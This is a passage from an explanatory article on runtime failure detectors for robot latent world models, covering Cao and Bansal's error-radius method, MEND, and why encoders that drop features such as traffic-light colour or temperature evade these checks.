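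Cao and Bansal then replayed recorded movements on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs. When the camera images arrived late, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival method. But the ensemble also prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. In a simulated task with altered timing, the ensemble had the lowest failure rate, though it often made the robot stall. Cao and Bansal's method also left more tasks unfinished under those conditions.

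The method reacts to errors, so it can't help if the first large error is the accident itself. Its statistical guarantee covers how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may no longer be true once the filter starts to change the robot's behaviour.

### Can these detectors see a dropped feature?

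*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets out two conditions for a good model. The encoder should recover everything about the state of the world, and the predicted representation should match the representation of what actually happens next. Both MEND and the method of Cao and Bansal test only the second condition.

If an encoder drops the colour of traffic lights, the colour is missing from the real representations MEND learns from, the prediction it scores, and the errors its developers use to grade it. A forecast that misses a red light therefore counts as correct. Cao and Bansal compare two representations that both lack the colour, so missing the red light doesn't increase their radius.

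The detectors can still respond once a dropped feature affects something the encoder keeps, but the warning may come too late. With the wax, visible melting might eventually raise the error, but the temperature could already be over the limit.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) examines a check that can reveal some dropped features without human labels, because it uses the robot's own record of its actions. Suppose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, with probabilities p and 1 − p, lead from the same state to different outcomes that the encoder merges. The representations before and after the action then can't reveal which action the robot took. The best guess is the weighted average, and its mean squared error is

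$$p(1-p)\,\|a_1 - a_2\|^2$$

If a robot closes its gripper (1) half the time and leaves it open (0) otherwise, always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. An auditor who can't recover the action from the encoder's output with a lower error has evidence that the encoder loses the action's effect. This check covers only what the robot itself changes, which excludes most traffic lights and pedestrians.

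Metamers and decoded samples can reveal losses that nobody listed, but only if the losses are visible in an image and someone notices them. Temperature is neither visible nor an action, so detecting its loss required a second sensor. Kim and colleagues knew which sensor to add because they had designed the task around heat, and they acknowledge that missing information is harder to identify in more complex settings. On a street or in a kitchen, an auditor can find only the losses they think to test for or that another instrument happens to record.
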